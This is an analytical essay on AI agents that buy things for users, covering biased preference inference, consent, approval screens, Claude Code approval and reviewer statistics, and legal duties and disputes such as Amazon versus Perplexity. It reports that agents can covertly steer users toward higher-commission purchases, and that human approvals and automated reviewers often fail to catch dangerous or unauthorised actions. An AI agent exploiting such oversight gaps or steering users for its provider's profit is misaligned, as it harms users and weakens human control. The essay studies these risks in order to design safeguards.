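The two flights in the worked example also show how inference can serve a seller. If the agent's provider earns a percentage of each fare, it makes more money when the agent buys the $860 ticket. The provider can get that result just by leaving out the hypothesis that an hour is worth $15 to the traveller. Nobody has to lie to her or alter a record, and the agent can sincerely tell her that it chose the flight because she values her time.

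Fell's participants were aware of this danger. They liked the idea of an agent that knew their preferences and dealt with confusing energy tariffs, but some doubted that they could trust one from an energy supplier. At first they all wanted an agent that gave advice and acted only with their explicit permission, though some could imagine giving it more freedom once they trusted it.

OpenAI forbids its models to pursue revenue or upselling for the company as a goal. In one of its examples, a user with little money asks whether to upgrade from ChatGPT's free plan. The model should compare the plans and point out that the free one may be enough for the user's needs. OpenAI has also committed to optimising answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue.

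This commitment doesn't fully protect the traveller if a different company builds the travel agent on OpenAI's model. The Model Spec ranks developers' instructions above users', and one of its examples lets a shop tell the model to steer customers towards the shop's own products. Anthropic likewise wants Claude to follow a business customer's instructions if there is plausibly a legitimate reason for them, although users keep some protections that the business can't remove. Such rules are reasonable for a shop's own assistant, since a customer hardly expects a shop to recommend its competitors, but they are a poor fit for an agent that claims to act for the customer, because limits she can't see may restrict how it interprets her wishes.

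The traveller could protect herself better if the agent had to show her what it had assumed. She could then reject a claim such as "I chose the faster flight because I think you would pay $30 to save an hour." An auditor could also run the agent on many invented travellers and check whether its mistakes tend to make tickets more expensive. Unbiased mistakes should sometimes lead to cheaper tickets too, so a consistent tilt towards higher fares would be suspicious. A price cap would also limit how much a biased guess could cost her.

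### The profile as a privacy risk

A good profile is also valuable to other people. It can reveal whether someone is in debt, when she is away from home and which arguments persuade her. A thief who steals a detailed profile may be able to imitate her convincingly in messages to her family or her bank. This theft is harder to remedy than a stolen password, because she cannot easily change the personality that the profile describes.

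Because of this risk, Fell shared none of the survey, interview or agent data, although this made his study harder for others to check. He allowed only one AI service to process the data, under a university contract with assurances about where the service stored the data and that it would not train models on them. He designed the prompts to make participants hard to identify from the agent's description. He also warned participants about putting sensitive details in their descriptions and about the security risks of the copies he sent them. A company that runs agents for millions of people would be a far more attractive target than a study with 12 participants.

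The remedy for stereotypes makes this problem worse. An agent that knows only a few facts about the traveller has to treat her like other people who share those facts, and the obvious way to make it more accurate is to give it more information about her. Supporters of inference can answer that most tasks need only a small part of a profile. To choose between the two flights, the agent needs to know roughly what an hour is worth to her and whether she can enter the country where she changes planes, but it doesn't need her messages or medical history. It could also get both facts by asking her, which would take her less than a minute and leave much less for anyone to steal.

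## The view that the person should decide at the moments that matter

An agent that is unsure what the traveller wants can ask her. Supporters of this view would let it search and compare options on its own, but would require it to get her approval for each important action before taking it.

The case for asking the traveler to approve a purchase depends on what she knows when she answers. When she signed a mandate for one ticket under $900, she had not seen the tickets on sale. When the agent inferred what an hour is worth to her, it relied on a booking from a different trip. If it now shows her a non-refundable $640 ticket for a 58-hour journey, she can judge those 58 hours herself, and nobody has to work out what she would want if she knew the facts.

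The argument still holds if people construct their preferences while choosing, as Slovic found. The traveller may have had no opinion about very long layovers until she saw this one, in which case neither the mandate nor her booking history could have recorded her preference. The wording of the question may influence her answer, but she will have formed the preference herself.

Approval given in the moment is weaker evidence of what a user wants when they have already made a rule for exactly such moments. For example, a woman who told her agent in January that she wants to shop less will probably still approve buying a coat on a Friday night. When the agent asks for her approval, it could at least show her the January message next to the price.

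### Four conditions for consent

Clicking "yes" is not always consent. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires consent to be informed, specific and freely given, and lets people withdraw it at any time. The regulation covers personal data, not purchases, but its conditions are a good test whenever an agent asks for approval.

The conditions are hard to meet when a task has many steps. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) argue in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* that existing mechanisms treat consent as a single event, in which one person allows one service to do something for a stated purpose. The paper came from a three-day workshop of 30 experts in Valencia in March 2026, so it offers expert judgement, not measurements.

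To give informed consent, a user must know what she is agreeing to, but an agent often discovers the next step only after it has started. South describes agents that find a new service in an online registry partway through a task. The user must then decide whether to trust a company she has only just heard of. She may also overlook what others could infer from data that seems harmless. Someone who lets a pet-care assistant schedule deliveries may not realise that the schedule shows when her home is empty, which Jenkins and colleagues think could help scammers.

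Consent is specific if it covers a particular action, which is difficult to ensure when an agent's attempts can fail. In an example from the same paper, a user tells an agent to book a table, and the agent gives her address to a restaurant. The booking fails and the agent moves on to another restaurant, though the first still has her address. She agreed to a booking, but probably never thought about what each attempt would disclose, or to whom.

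Consent is freely given only if the user can refuse without undue pressure. Jenkins and colleagues distinguish persuasion, which openly appeals to a person's judgement, from manipulation, which covertly undermines it. A countdown next to the "buy" button could pressure the traveller into agreeing, especially if the agent hides the other flights. The agent's purpose matters too. Telling a user to stand up may serve her if the reason is that her vital signs suggest a health risk, but it may exploit her if the aim is mainly to meet her insurer's requirements.

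Withdrawal is the hardest condition to meet once several agents are involved. Suppose the traveller calls off her trip after her agent has sent a scan of her passport to a visa agent. Revoking the agents' tokens can stop both agents from using them again, but it can't delete the scan, and Jenkins and colleagues warn that other companies may already have stored such data. Her agent should therefore wait until she has chosen a flight before sending the scan, and tell her beforehand that sending it can't be undone.

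### People who never agreed

The user's consent, however careful, covers only the user. South gives the example of a chief financial officer whose agent answers questions in a company chat channel. The agent can see salaries because the officer can, so it may reveal them to everyone in the channel. The officer agreed to let the agent use his access, but the employees never agreed to have their salaries shared.

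Jenkins and colleagues think that when an agent acts for several people, those people will need ways to negotiate and to consent as a group. For a family holiday, each adult could approve the use of their own passport and their share of the cost. Bystanders are harder to protect because they may never have dealt with the agent, so it has no occasion to ask them. A better approval screen for the user would not help them. Their protection depends on limits to what a user may authorise.

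### When an agent should ask

Each question takes some of the user's attention, so an agent needs a rule for when to ask. The Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz proposed one in 1999 for mixed-initiative interfaces, in which either the person or the program can take the next step. He tested his ideas in LookOut, an email assistant that decided when to help with scheduling meetings. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, calculates the expected value of an action as

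$$EU(A \mid E) = p(G \mid E)\,u(A, G) + [1 - p(G \mid E)]\,u(A, \neg G)$$

Here A is the action, E is the evidence, and G means that the user has the goal that the action would serve. The value u is high if she has the goal and low if she doesn't. The program makes the same calculation for doing nothing and for asking, and picks the best of the three. It therefore acts when the probability that she has the goal is high, does nothing when it is low, and asks when it is in between.

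An agent making a purchase should check with the person first when the chance of a mistake, multiplied by the harm it would do, outweighs the inconvenience of asking. Otherwise, it should go ahead.

In the earlier calculation, the agent concluded that the traveller had an 11% chance of caring only about price. Suppose it now prefers a faster flight that costs $200 more. If she cares only about price, buying that flight wastes $200. Suppose also that she would pay $5 to avoid being interrupted.

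| Ticket | Cost of a mistake | Expected loss without asking | Cost of asking | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-refundable | $200 | 0.11 × $200 = $22 | $5 | Ask |
| Refundable for a $10 fee | $10 | 0.11 × $10 = $1.10 | $5 | Buy |

The agent would have to be at least 97.5% sure that the traveller wanted the non-refundable ticket to buy it without asking her, but only 50% sure for the refundable one. It can therefore buy a refundable ticket in some cases where it would otherwise have to ask.

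How disruptive a question is also depends on when it is asked. Horvitz had LookOut wait longer before offering help with a long message, since the user would still be reading it. An AI travel agent could likewise hold a question until morning if the fare will still be available.

The rule's weakness is that it relies on the agent to estimate its own chance of error. If the agent wrongly puts the chance of a mistake at 2%, the expected loss falls to $4 and it buys without asking. It also can't estimate the risk of a problem it hasn't considered, such as the transit visa. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) offers some encouraging evidence. Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software on a programmer's computer, asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. The company cautions that the agent may still stop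 at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. A fixed rule, such as "always ask before a non-refundable purchase over $100", is cruder but doesn't depend on the agent's estimate of its own error.

### What an approval screen should show

Once the agent has decided to ask, the traveller needs enough information to answer. For the bad ticket, her screen could contain the following.

| The screen shows | For this ticket |
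|---|---|
| The exact action | Buy one ticket from Melbourne to Washington, D.C., leaving on 16 January, for $640 |
| The consequences | The journey takes 58 hours. Another flight takes 29 hours and costs $700 |
| Whether she can undo it | No refund |
| How she approves | With a passkey on her phone |

The comparison with the other flight is important because, without it, she might assume that every cheap ticket involves such a journey. The screen should also make refusing or choosing the other flight as easy as saying yes.

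The details should come from the airline's own data, because an agent that has misunderstood her will probably describe the ticket misleadingly. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar precaution. The automated reviewer of Claude Code's actions sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to make a bad decision, as they might a human reviewer.

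Her approval should apply only to the purchase on the screen. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, SUDP, in which the user approves a standardised description of one operation. A separate program holds her credentials and carries out the operation only if it matches that description. If the fare rose from $640 to $700 after she approved, the purchase would no longer match the description and the agent would have to ask again.

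The agent must also be unable to approve its own request. South recommends an existing standard, Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication, which sends the request through a separate channel to a device the user trusts, such as her phone. The agent pauses until she answers. She does not have to be at her computer, but the fare may disappear while the agent waits.

### What people want to delegate and to keep

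How much say people want depends on the task. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. The researchers wrote 45 scenarios, five for each of nine areas of life. Each participant saw one random scenario from each area, which produced 2,601 ratings. The main question was how much of the task the participant would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, from 0 ("none") to 4 ("the entire amount").

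| Area | Average | "None" | "The entire amount" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel (highest average) | 2.40 | 10.4% | 21.1% |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | 18.7% | 17.0% |
| Mental health and emotional support (lowest average) | 1.51 | 31.8% | 10.0% |
| All nine areas | 2.06 | 16.0% | 15.0% |

Even for travel, the average is between "a moderate amount" and "a lot". For personal finance, about as many participants wanted to hand over everything as wanted to hand over nothing, so one default would suit few people.

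People who trusted the AI more wanted to delegate more, and this was the strongest association in the study. Privacy concerns made no measurable difference once Wheeler and colleagues controlled for trust and the other factors. Participants who worried that automation would make life less exciting or fulfilling wanted to delegate less. For them, an approval screen may come too late. Someone who enjoys planning a holiday loses that pleasure if the agent plans the whole trip and only then asks for approval.

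Wheeler and colleagues also asked participants who wanted some AI help how the system should do the task. They conclude that people often want "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and the person keeps control of important decisions. One participant wanted a scheduling agent to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". But participants explicitly reserved the right to review, approve or decide in only 8.8% of the 2,156 usable answers, while they asked the AI to carry out the task itself in 48.0%. The true share who want that control may be higher, because the question did not mention approval and some people may have taken it for granted.

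All the scenarios were hypothetical, and 88% of participants considered themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about AI. People's regrets after delegating real tasks would be better evidence of which decisions they need a say in.

### Approval without reading

The main objection to this view is South's warning that people stop reading requests when they get too many. One person could have dozens of agents making thousands of decisions a day. Users would then be less safe, even though they had formally agreed to everything. Jenkins and colleagues point out that the same thing happened with cookie banners on websites.

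Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission, up from the 93% the company had reported earlier. That rate alone doesn't prove users are careless, because most commands are harmless and should be approved.

An experiment by Anthropic gives better evidence. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks with the agent. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

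Anthropic used the result to justify a change to its product. The testers also worked in a test environment and had no project of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual. But low stakes can't easily explain why the rate fell during the sessions, since the stakes didn't change. The fall may partly reflect which testers remained, if those who clicked quickly were more likely to reach 50 requests.

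Inattention also changes the calculation for the flight, which assumed that the traveller would read the question and answer correctly. If she caught the mistake only 13.6% of the time, asking would prevent about $3 of the $22 expected loss but cost $5. Asking would be worthwhile only if she caught it more than 23% of the time. She probably would, because a 58-hour journey is easier to understand than a line of code. But each unnecessary question makes her less likely to notice the one that matters, so asking costs more than the $5 for a single interruption.

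Many users turn approval requests off, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions now start that way. Anthropic found in February that newer users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% among people who had used it about 750 times. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. The company takes this as a sign that experienced users still supervise the agent, but do so by watching it and stepping in when something goes wrong. That can work for programmers because they can often restore an earlier version of their code, but the traveller can't get her money back once the agent has bought a non-refundable ticket.

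### Asking less often

One remedy is to have the user approve several steps together. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes but only 3% of its requests for permission, which suggests that they read plans more closely. They may also reject a plan because they have thought of a better one, so the higher rejection rate does not show that they would spot a dangerous step.

A plan also comes too early to show what the agent will find. A traveller who approved "Book the cheapest flight and a hotel near the wedding" would not know that the journey takes 58 hours, so she would lose the main advantage of deciding late. The agent could instead finish its search and show her the flight and the hotel on one screen before buying either. This works as long as the search doesn't commit her to anything.

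Another remedy is to sort actions into risk tiers and ask only about the dangerous ones. Anthropic examined almost a million actions that agents took through its public programming interface, and its own model classified only 0.8% of them as irreversible. At that rate, an agent that took 500 actions would ask about four of them. Nearly half of the actions were software work, though, and the share is probably higher for an agent that shops and sends messages. Risk tiers can also miss small disclosures, such as giving a restaurant an address, which look trivial but which the user can't take back.

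Software can also predict the user's answer instead of asking. Zhou and Zhang mention systems that learn which data a person would share in which situation, and others in which users set reusable rules to allow an action, deny it or ask. Reusable rules are still the user's own decisions, but a predicted approval is only another inference about her, so it isn't the better evidence that approval was supposed to provide.

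Anthropic has gone furthest in replacing approvals. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent read files and edit those in the current project without review. The automated reviewer checks riskier actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous or unauthorised. It stopped 89% of the commands that the testers had seen, far more than the testers did. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

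The reviewer was worse at judging what a user had agreed to. In an earlier test on 52 real actions that exceeded what users had authorised, it missed 17%. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change does not give permission to overwrite the project's history. Such a reviewer might stop an agent from sending the traveller's card number to a stranger, but it would have as much trouble as the agent deciding whether "the cheapest flight" covers a 58-hour journey.

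Prediction is less risky when an agent uses it only to decide which questions to ask. Jenkins and colleagues suggest that an agent learn what the user wants and ask when it departs from the expected path, though they leave open how large a departure should trigger a request. The traveller's agent could ask her about the 58-hour trip but not about a refundable 25-hour trip like others she has approved.

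## The view that agents need legal duties to the people they serve

The company that supplies an agent usually builds the safeguards too. It designs the approval screen, stores the user's profile and keeps the log. If it earns more when the agent chooses badly for the user, it has a reason to make those safeguards weak. Supporters of legal duties therefore want the law to require loyalty to the user and to settle who pays for an agent's mistakes.

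If the provider earns 5% of the fare, it gets $35 when the traveller's agent buys the $700 ticket and $43 when the agent buys the $860 one. The provider gains $8 when she spends an extra $160, which would add up to $8 million over a million such bookings. An approval screen would help if it showed both tickets, but the provider decides what the screen shows. Engineers could build an agent that ignores commissions, but a provider that depends on commissions has little reason to sell one. Competition would give it a reason only if customers could tell when an agent had steered them.

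Privacy settings have the same weakness, because the user relies on the provider to make them work. CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature* reports on a lawsuit that two users filed in November 2026. They allege that after they switched off the collection of the addresses of websites they visited, Perplexity kept collecting them. No court has tested the claim. Still, an ordinary user can't easily check whether a switch works, while a court can order a company to hand over its records.

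### What a human agent would owe the traveller

If the traveller hired a human travel agent, the law of agency would already answer many of these questions. In American law, the agent has actual authority to buy a ticket if he reasonably believes, from what the traveller has said and done, that she wants him to buy it. He has to interpret her words as a sensible person would. If she asked for the cheapest flight and it took 58 hours, he would have reason to doubt that she wanted it, so he should probably ask her before buying it.

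The doctrine of apparent authority protects the airline. If the traveller's own conduct led the airline to reasonably believe that the agent was allowed to buy for her, she has to honour the purchase even if the agent went beyond her wishes. She can then claim her loss from the agent.

The duty of loyalty requires an agent to act for his client's benefit in everything connected with the job. If he is buying her a plane ticket, he may not take a commission from the airline unless she agrees to it after he has told her the relevant facts. If he takes one secretly, a court can make him give it up even if he chose a good ticket. This matters when the commission may have steered his choice, because she doesn't have to prove which ticket he would have bought without it.

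An AI agent fits these rules badly because it is not a legal person. It can't agree to serve anyone or pay compensation, and it is unclear what it would mean for software to "reasonably believe" something. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit, in the Perplexity case, called Comet's assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The court expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions in other contexts, such as tort claims (claims for compensation for a wrong).

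If the agent is only a tool, the traveller is responsible for what she does with it, and the tool owes her no loyalty. The provider could owe her that loyalty instead, since it is a legal person, has money and decides how the agent ranks flights. But a provider can describe itself in its terms as only a seller of software, and sellers normally owe their customers no duty of loyalty. A statute could impose the duty regardless of the provider's terms, without treating the agent as a legal person.

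### The European Law Institute's model rules

The European Law Institute (ELI), an independent non-profit that recommends legal reforms, has drafted rules for what it calls digital assistants, AI systems that buy things for consumers. Its *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025) announced their adoption in April 2025. The 25 articles cover how suppliers design and supply the assistants, the contracts consumers make through them, and suppliers' liability to third parties. The rules are a proposal to legislators and have no legal force.

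The rules distinguish the traveller's contract with the supplier of her agent from the contract made with the airline when the agent buys a ticket. Attribution, the legal rule that treats the agent's act as the act of a particular person, decides whether the second contract binds her.

ELI's position on attribution has changed. Its *Guiding Principles for Automated Decision-Making in the EU* (2022) attributed an automated decision to the operator, the party that decides to use the system. An interim report, *EU Consumer Law and Automated Decision-Making (ADM)* (2023), attributed all of a digital assistant's actions to the consumer who deployed it. If the assistant did something unexpected, the consumer could seek redress from the assistant's supplier, and national law would determine whether the contract with the trader was valid.

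The 2025 rules added an exception in Article 22, which limits the attribution of an assistant's actions to the consumer if the assistant's behaviour deviates from reasonable expectations (European Law Institute, *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II*, 2025).

It is hard to say whether the 58-hour ticket would qualify. The airline could argue that a program told to buy the cheapest flight can be expected to do so. The traveller could reply that nobody expects an assistant to buy such a ticket without mentioning the layover, especially if its supplier advertised that it understands what people mean. A court would have to choose between two of the standards Gabriel distinguished, the traveller's instruction and her intention.

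ELI justifies making the consumer responsible by giving her control. Article 6 requires the supplier to let her confirm the assistant's decisions, object to them, or opt out entirely. If her confirmation was required, the assistant would wait for her approval before buying anything. But if she could only object, it could announce the 58-hour ticket and buy it unless she stopped it within, say, an hour, which she couldn't do if she was asleep.

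The 2023 report also proposed that consumers be able to set and revise the assistant's parameters, and that suppliers disclose any they had set in advance. A supplier might, for example, limit an agent to ten airlines. A traveller who didn't know this would think "the cheapest flight" meant the cheapest on the market.

Articles 12 and 15 cover conflicts of interest and the supplier's duty to warn users about problematic trading partners. The 2023 report had considered requiring an assistant to serve only the consumer's interests, but concluded that full and clear disclosure of conflicts was more practical. Its discussion concerned assistants built into smart products or shopping platforms, whose makers have their own commercial interests.

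A duty to disclose is weaker than a duty of loyalty. Under a duty to disclose, a provider can still rank the $860 ticket first if it tells the traveller that it earns $43 on that ticket and $35 on the other. Under a duty of loyalty, it would have to rank the tickets as if neither paid a commission. Disclosure may be enough when she compares the two tickets herself, but it helps her little when the agent buys a ticket on its own at night.

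### Who pays for the ticket

The Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the UN's trade law commission (UNCITRAL) adopted in 2024, covers both business and consumer contracts. It takes effect only in countries that adopt it. By default, it attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and an unexpected result alone does not change this. The other party loses the right to rely on the action only if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

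This second condition protects the airline. Some people choose very long journeys to save money, so the airline cannot tell from the sale of a 58-hour ticket what this traveller expected. She would have to pay under the Model Law, even if no reasonable person would have expected her agent to buy the ticket.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every US state has adopted, recognises contracts made by "electronic agents" even if no human reviewed them. The federal E-Sign Act of 2000 has a similar rule, provided the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. Neither statute has a general exception for an agent that misunderstood its user.

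The Uniform Act lets people undo some mistakes. Suppose the traveller types "2" instead of "1" when buying a ticket on an airline's automated website, and the site gives her no chance to correct it. She can cancel if she promptly reports the error, follows the airline's reasonable instructions for returning what she received and has not benefited from it. But this rule covers an individual's error in dealing with someone else's electronic agent, so it fits the 58-hour ticket poorly, because her own agent made that mistake.

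The table shows how each set of rules applies to that ticket and to a clearer malfunction, in which the agent repeats a request and buys the same passenger a second, identical ticket.

| Rules | The 58-hour ticket | The second, identical ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Agency law, with a human agent | The traveller pays the airline, but can claim from the agent if he should have known better | The airline refunds her if it knew her limit was one ticket. Otherwise she pays and claims from the agent |
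| ELI's 2025 rules | The traveller, unless a court finds that the purchase deviated from reasonable expectations | Probably the airline, which may have a claim against the supplier |
| UNCITRAL's Model Law | The traveller | The airline, if it should have noticed the duplicate |
| US electronic-transactions law | Probably the traveller | Unsettled by these statutes, so ordinary contract law decides |

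The traveller may still have a claim against the company that supplied the agent, but its success would depend on her contract with that company. The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants* describes a project with UNCITRAL to write standard clauses for such contracts, since the Model Law provides none.

### The objection that traders pay for other people's software

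Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, worried at the webinar that ELI's rules would be unfair to traders when a digital assistant behaved unpredictably. The airline in the flight case sold a genuine ticket at the advertised price. It didn't choose the traveller's agent and can't see her instructions, so it can't tell whether the agent deviated from what she could expect. If she can cancel for that reason, the airline may be left with an empty seat because of another company's software. Some customers would also be tempted to blame their agent for a purchase they merely regretted.

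A natural reply is that the supplier should ultimately pay, because it can correct the fault for all its customers and insure against the remaining risk, while an airline can do neither. Participants in the webinar discussed suppliers as the "best risk avoiders" in this sense. The airline would refund the traveller and recover the money from the supplier, but it would still bear the loss if the supplier were insolvent or beyond the reach of the courts.

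Tang thought some of the liability rules might be too burdensome for suppliers and discourage innovation. Dirk Staudenmayer, an official in the European Commission's justice department, praised the legal certainty the rules would bring but warned that some might go too far.

UNCITRAL's condition about what the other party knew seems fairer to the airline, but it leaves the traveller with the loss in most honest misunderstandings. ELI's exception makes sense if she can show that the software malfunctioned and the airline can claim from the supplier. The argument for shifting the loss is much weaker if she simply gave a bad instruction.

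Tang also doubted that ELI had departed from agency law by calling digital assistants "tools", because the rules give them several features of agents. Article 22 has a similar effect to actual authority, since both depend on whether an act fits what someone could reasonably expect or believe. But apparent authority would protect an airline that reasonably relied on the agent, and Article 22 may not.

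### Whether a shop may refuse a user's agent

A trader that might have to pay for an agent's mistakes has a reason to exclude agents. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, by Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), identifies three legal grounds on which US websites can do this.

Websites can try to block AI agents under the federal anti-hacking law or under contract law, since many sites' terms of service ban bots or the sharing of logins. They can also sue for trespass to chattels, which protects physical property such as servers. In 2000, a court used it to stop an auction aggregator whose crawler accounted for about 1.5% of eBay's daily traffic. Trespass cases like this are rare because the website has to show harm or a reasonable expectation of it.

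Amazon won a temporary ban on Perplexity's Comet under anti-hacking law but lost it in August, because the court held that the user was entering Amazon's computers. This was not obvious, since Comet's assistant sends screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity's servers to get its instructions, according to the ruling as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). At the hearing, one judge suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. Another asked whether an AI agent ever has intent, according to a Stockopedia news report.

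The court ruled as it did partly because, under Amazon's theory, ordinary users might face criminal liability for using an agent. But it noted in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Commenting on McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks what this means for Perplexity's users, since Amazon might now bring claims against them. He also expects courts to look more closely at how providers help their users, and to hold a provider responsible if it does too much.

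Amazon called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" when it asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, Law360 reports in *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. After the court refused, Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. In it, Amazon relied more on contract law and accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*).

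Perplexity asked the trial court to dismiss the new complaint. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about actions by Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). The judge then removed parts of the complaint but allowed Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, published on 1 December). At this stage a court decides only whether claims can go forward, so the ruling does not establish that Perplexity did anything wrong.

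### Amazon's dispute with Meta

Meta launched a personal AI agent called Muse on 8 September 2026. It can send emails, fill in forms and shop with a single-use card. Amazon asked Meta to stop Muse from using Amazon's shop. Meta declined, and Amazon began blocking Muse on 20 September. Customers who sent Muse to Amazon saw a message saying that access by an "unauthorized AI agent" violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed". This wording suggests that Amazon was relying on its contract with those customers.

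Amazon objected that Meta had never told it Muse would use the shop, and that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' credentials. Meta had said at the launch that credentials go into secure storage, where Muse can use them without seeing them. Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall* adds that Muse asks users to confirm sensitive actions and that a second agent, Sentinel, must approve anything Muse sends online. These precautions might protect a customer's password, but they don't show Amazon that an agent is shopping.

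Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Amazon says its own Buy for Me feature, which shops on other companies' websites, identifies itself and lets brands opt out. The comparison is weaker for an agent that does only what its user could do herself, because a restaurant that refuses to work with a delivery app doesn't usually check whether the person collecting an order is doing so for someone else.

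Both companies also have financial motives. According to The Indian Express, Perplexity says Amazon is suing to protect its advertising, because agents "don't have eyeballs" to see it. Amazon complains that agents bypass its personalised pages and show customers products chosen without using their shopping history. Those pages may help some customers, but they also let Amazon influence what people buy.

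The August ruling may not protect Muse as it protected Comet. Muse runs in a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software. If that machine is on Meta's servers, a court could more easily find that Meta itself accesses Amazon's computers.

### The case for delegation rights

It seems odd to let the traveller buy a ticket on a website herself but not have a program buy it for her. Pattison and colleagues argue that her agent needs no separate right to access the website, because it is only her means of using a right she already has. They want a strong presumption against blocking such agents. In return, agents would have to identify their purpose and who authorised them, and websites would have to disclose how they treat agents. A website could still restrict agents to prevent concrete harm, but only by the least restrictive means.

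*Delegation Rights*, by Zhang and Xu (2026), gives this right a narrower definition. A delegation right lets an account holder authorise an automated proxy to use privileges she already has. It has four limits:

- It is revocable, so the user can end the agent's access.
- It is identity-preserving, so the agent represents her and does not become a new owner of the account.
- It is scope-limited, so the agent can't do anything her account doesn't allow.
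- It is mode-specific, so it concerns only how she uses her account, by hand or through an agent.

The right would not let an agent copy a whole website or get around security checks, and it would not entitle the agent's provider to enter without a user.

Zhang and Xu's economic argument is about hold-up, in which one party waits until another has invested and then demands a share of the gains. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company would spend $6 million adapting its agent to one shop, and that the agent would then produce gains of $10 million. If the shop can't block the agent, the company and its users come out $4 million ahead. If the shop can, it may wait until the agent is ready and demand half the gains for letting it in. The company and its users would then get $5 million, which is less than the company spent. The company foresees this and doesn't adapt the agent, so the $4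 million net gain is lost.

Shops also have legitimate reasons to refuse agents. Automated visits can overload their computers and weaken the signals they use to detect fraud. An agent reading a user's messages may expose information about other people, who never authorised it. The agent's provider doesn't bear all of this harm, so it may spend too little on preventing it. As Zhang and Xu point out, a ban on agents can both protect security and keep out a competitor.

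Zhang and Xu propose "certified delegation". To be certified, an agent would have to meet verifiable standards, such as explicit authorisation, an audit trail, limits on the number of requests and minimal data use. A website could not refuse a certified agent merely for being automated, but could still refuse uncertified ones. In their simulations, this worked better than letting either websites or users alone decide on access. They chose the simulations' values to illustrate the model, so the results are not estimates for Amazon or any other company.

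If Amazon's account is accurate, Muse would be a poor candidate for certification, because a shop can't check the authority of an agent that doesn't identify itself. If Muse did identify itself and met the standards, Amazon would need a better reason for refusing it than a wish not to take part. But if the big platforms controlled the certifier, they could set standards that only their own agents met.

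The European Law Institute's 2023 report proposed a similar exchange, under which traders should not impose general, arbitrary or unjustified bans on digital assistants, but both consumers and traders should disclose when they use one. Disclosure alone may be too weak. In its terms, Amazon asks agents to identify themselves with a short text in each request, which an opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine compares to asking people to state their names at an unmonitored door. A signed delegation credential would be much harder to fake than that text.

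A right of access does not make an agent loyal to its user. Zhang and Xu treat the user and the agent's provider as allies against the platform, but a provider that earns commissions has a conflict of interest with its user. If the law gave the traveller's agent access to every shop without requiring loyalty, the provider might replace the shop as the company that steers her.

### From legal duties to technical requirements

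A court can enforce these duties only if the software produces the necessary evidence and can carry out the user's decisions. ELI's 2022 principles already suggested similar requirements. The list in Rodriguez de las Heras (2025), one of ELI's reporters on the 2025 rules, includes traceable decisions, reasoned decisions and human review of significant ones. For an agent that buys flights, the duties would require roughly the following.

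| Legal duty | What the system needs |
|---|---|
| Take responsibility for expected actions only | A log of the user's instruction, the options found, what the agent showed her and what it did |
| Disclose conflicts of interest | The commission on each option, shown before the purchase and kept with the ranking |
| Let the user set parameters | A screen with every setting she can change and every limit the supplier has set |
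| Let her confirm or object | A pause before the purchase, with a clear deadline if silence counts as agreement |
| Let her opt out | A control that stops the agent and that the language model cannot override |
| Disclose that an agent is acting | A verifiable identifier in each request |
| Warn her about problematic traders | A way to match known problems with the sellers the agent is considering |

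The log has to include the tickets the agent did not buy. If it contains only the $860 purchase, nobody can tell that a $700 ticket was available. The supplier should not hold the only copy, since the supplier may be the defendant. An article in Infosecurity Magazine recommends signed receipts and logs that can be added to but not changed. The traveller and the airline could each keep a copy of the receipts, so that no party could secretly change the record of the purchase.

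Disclosure of commissions has to cover more than the individual sale. An airline might pay the provider a yearly bonus for reaching a sales target. The agent would then have a reason to favour that airline even if the commission on a single ticket were zero. To disclose this, the system would need access to the provider's business agreements, which the engineers who build the agent may never see.

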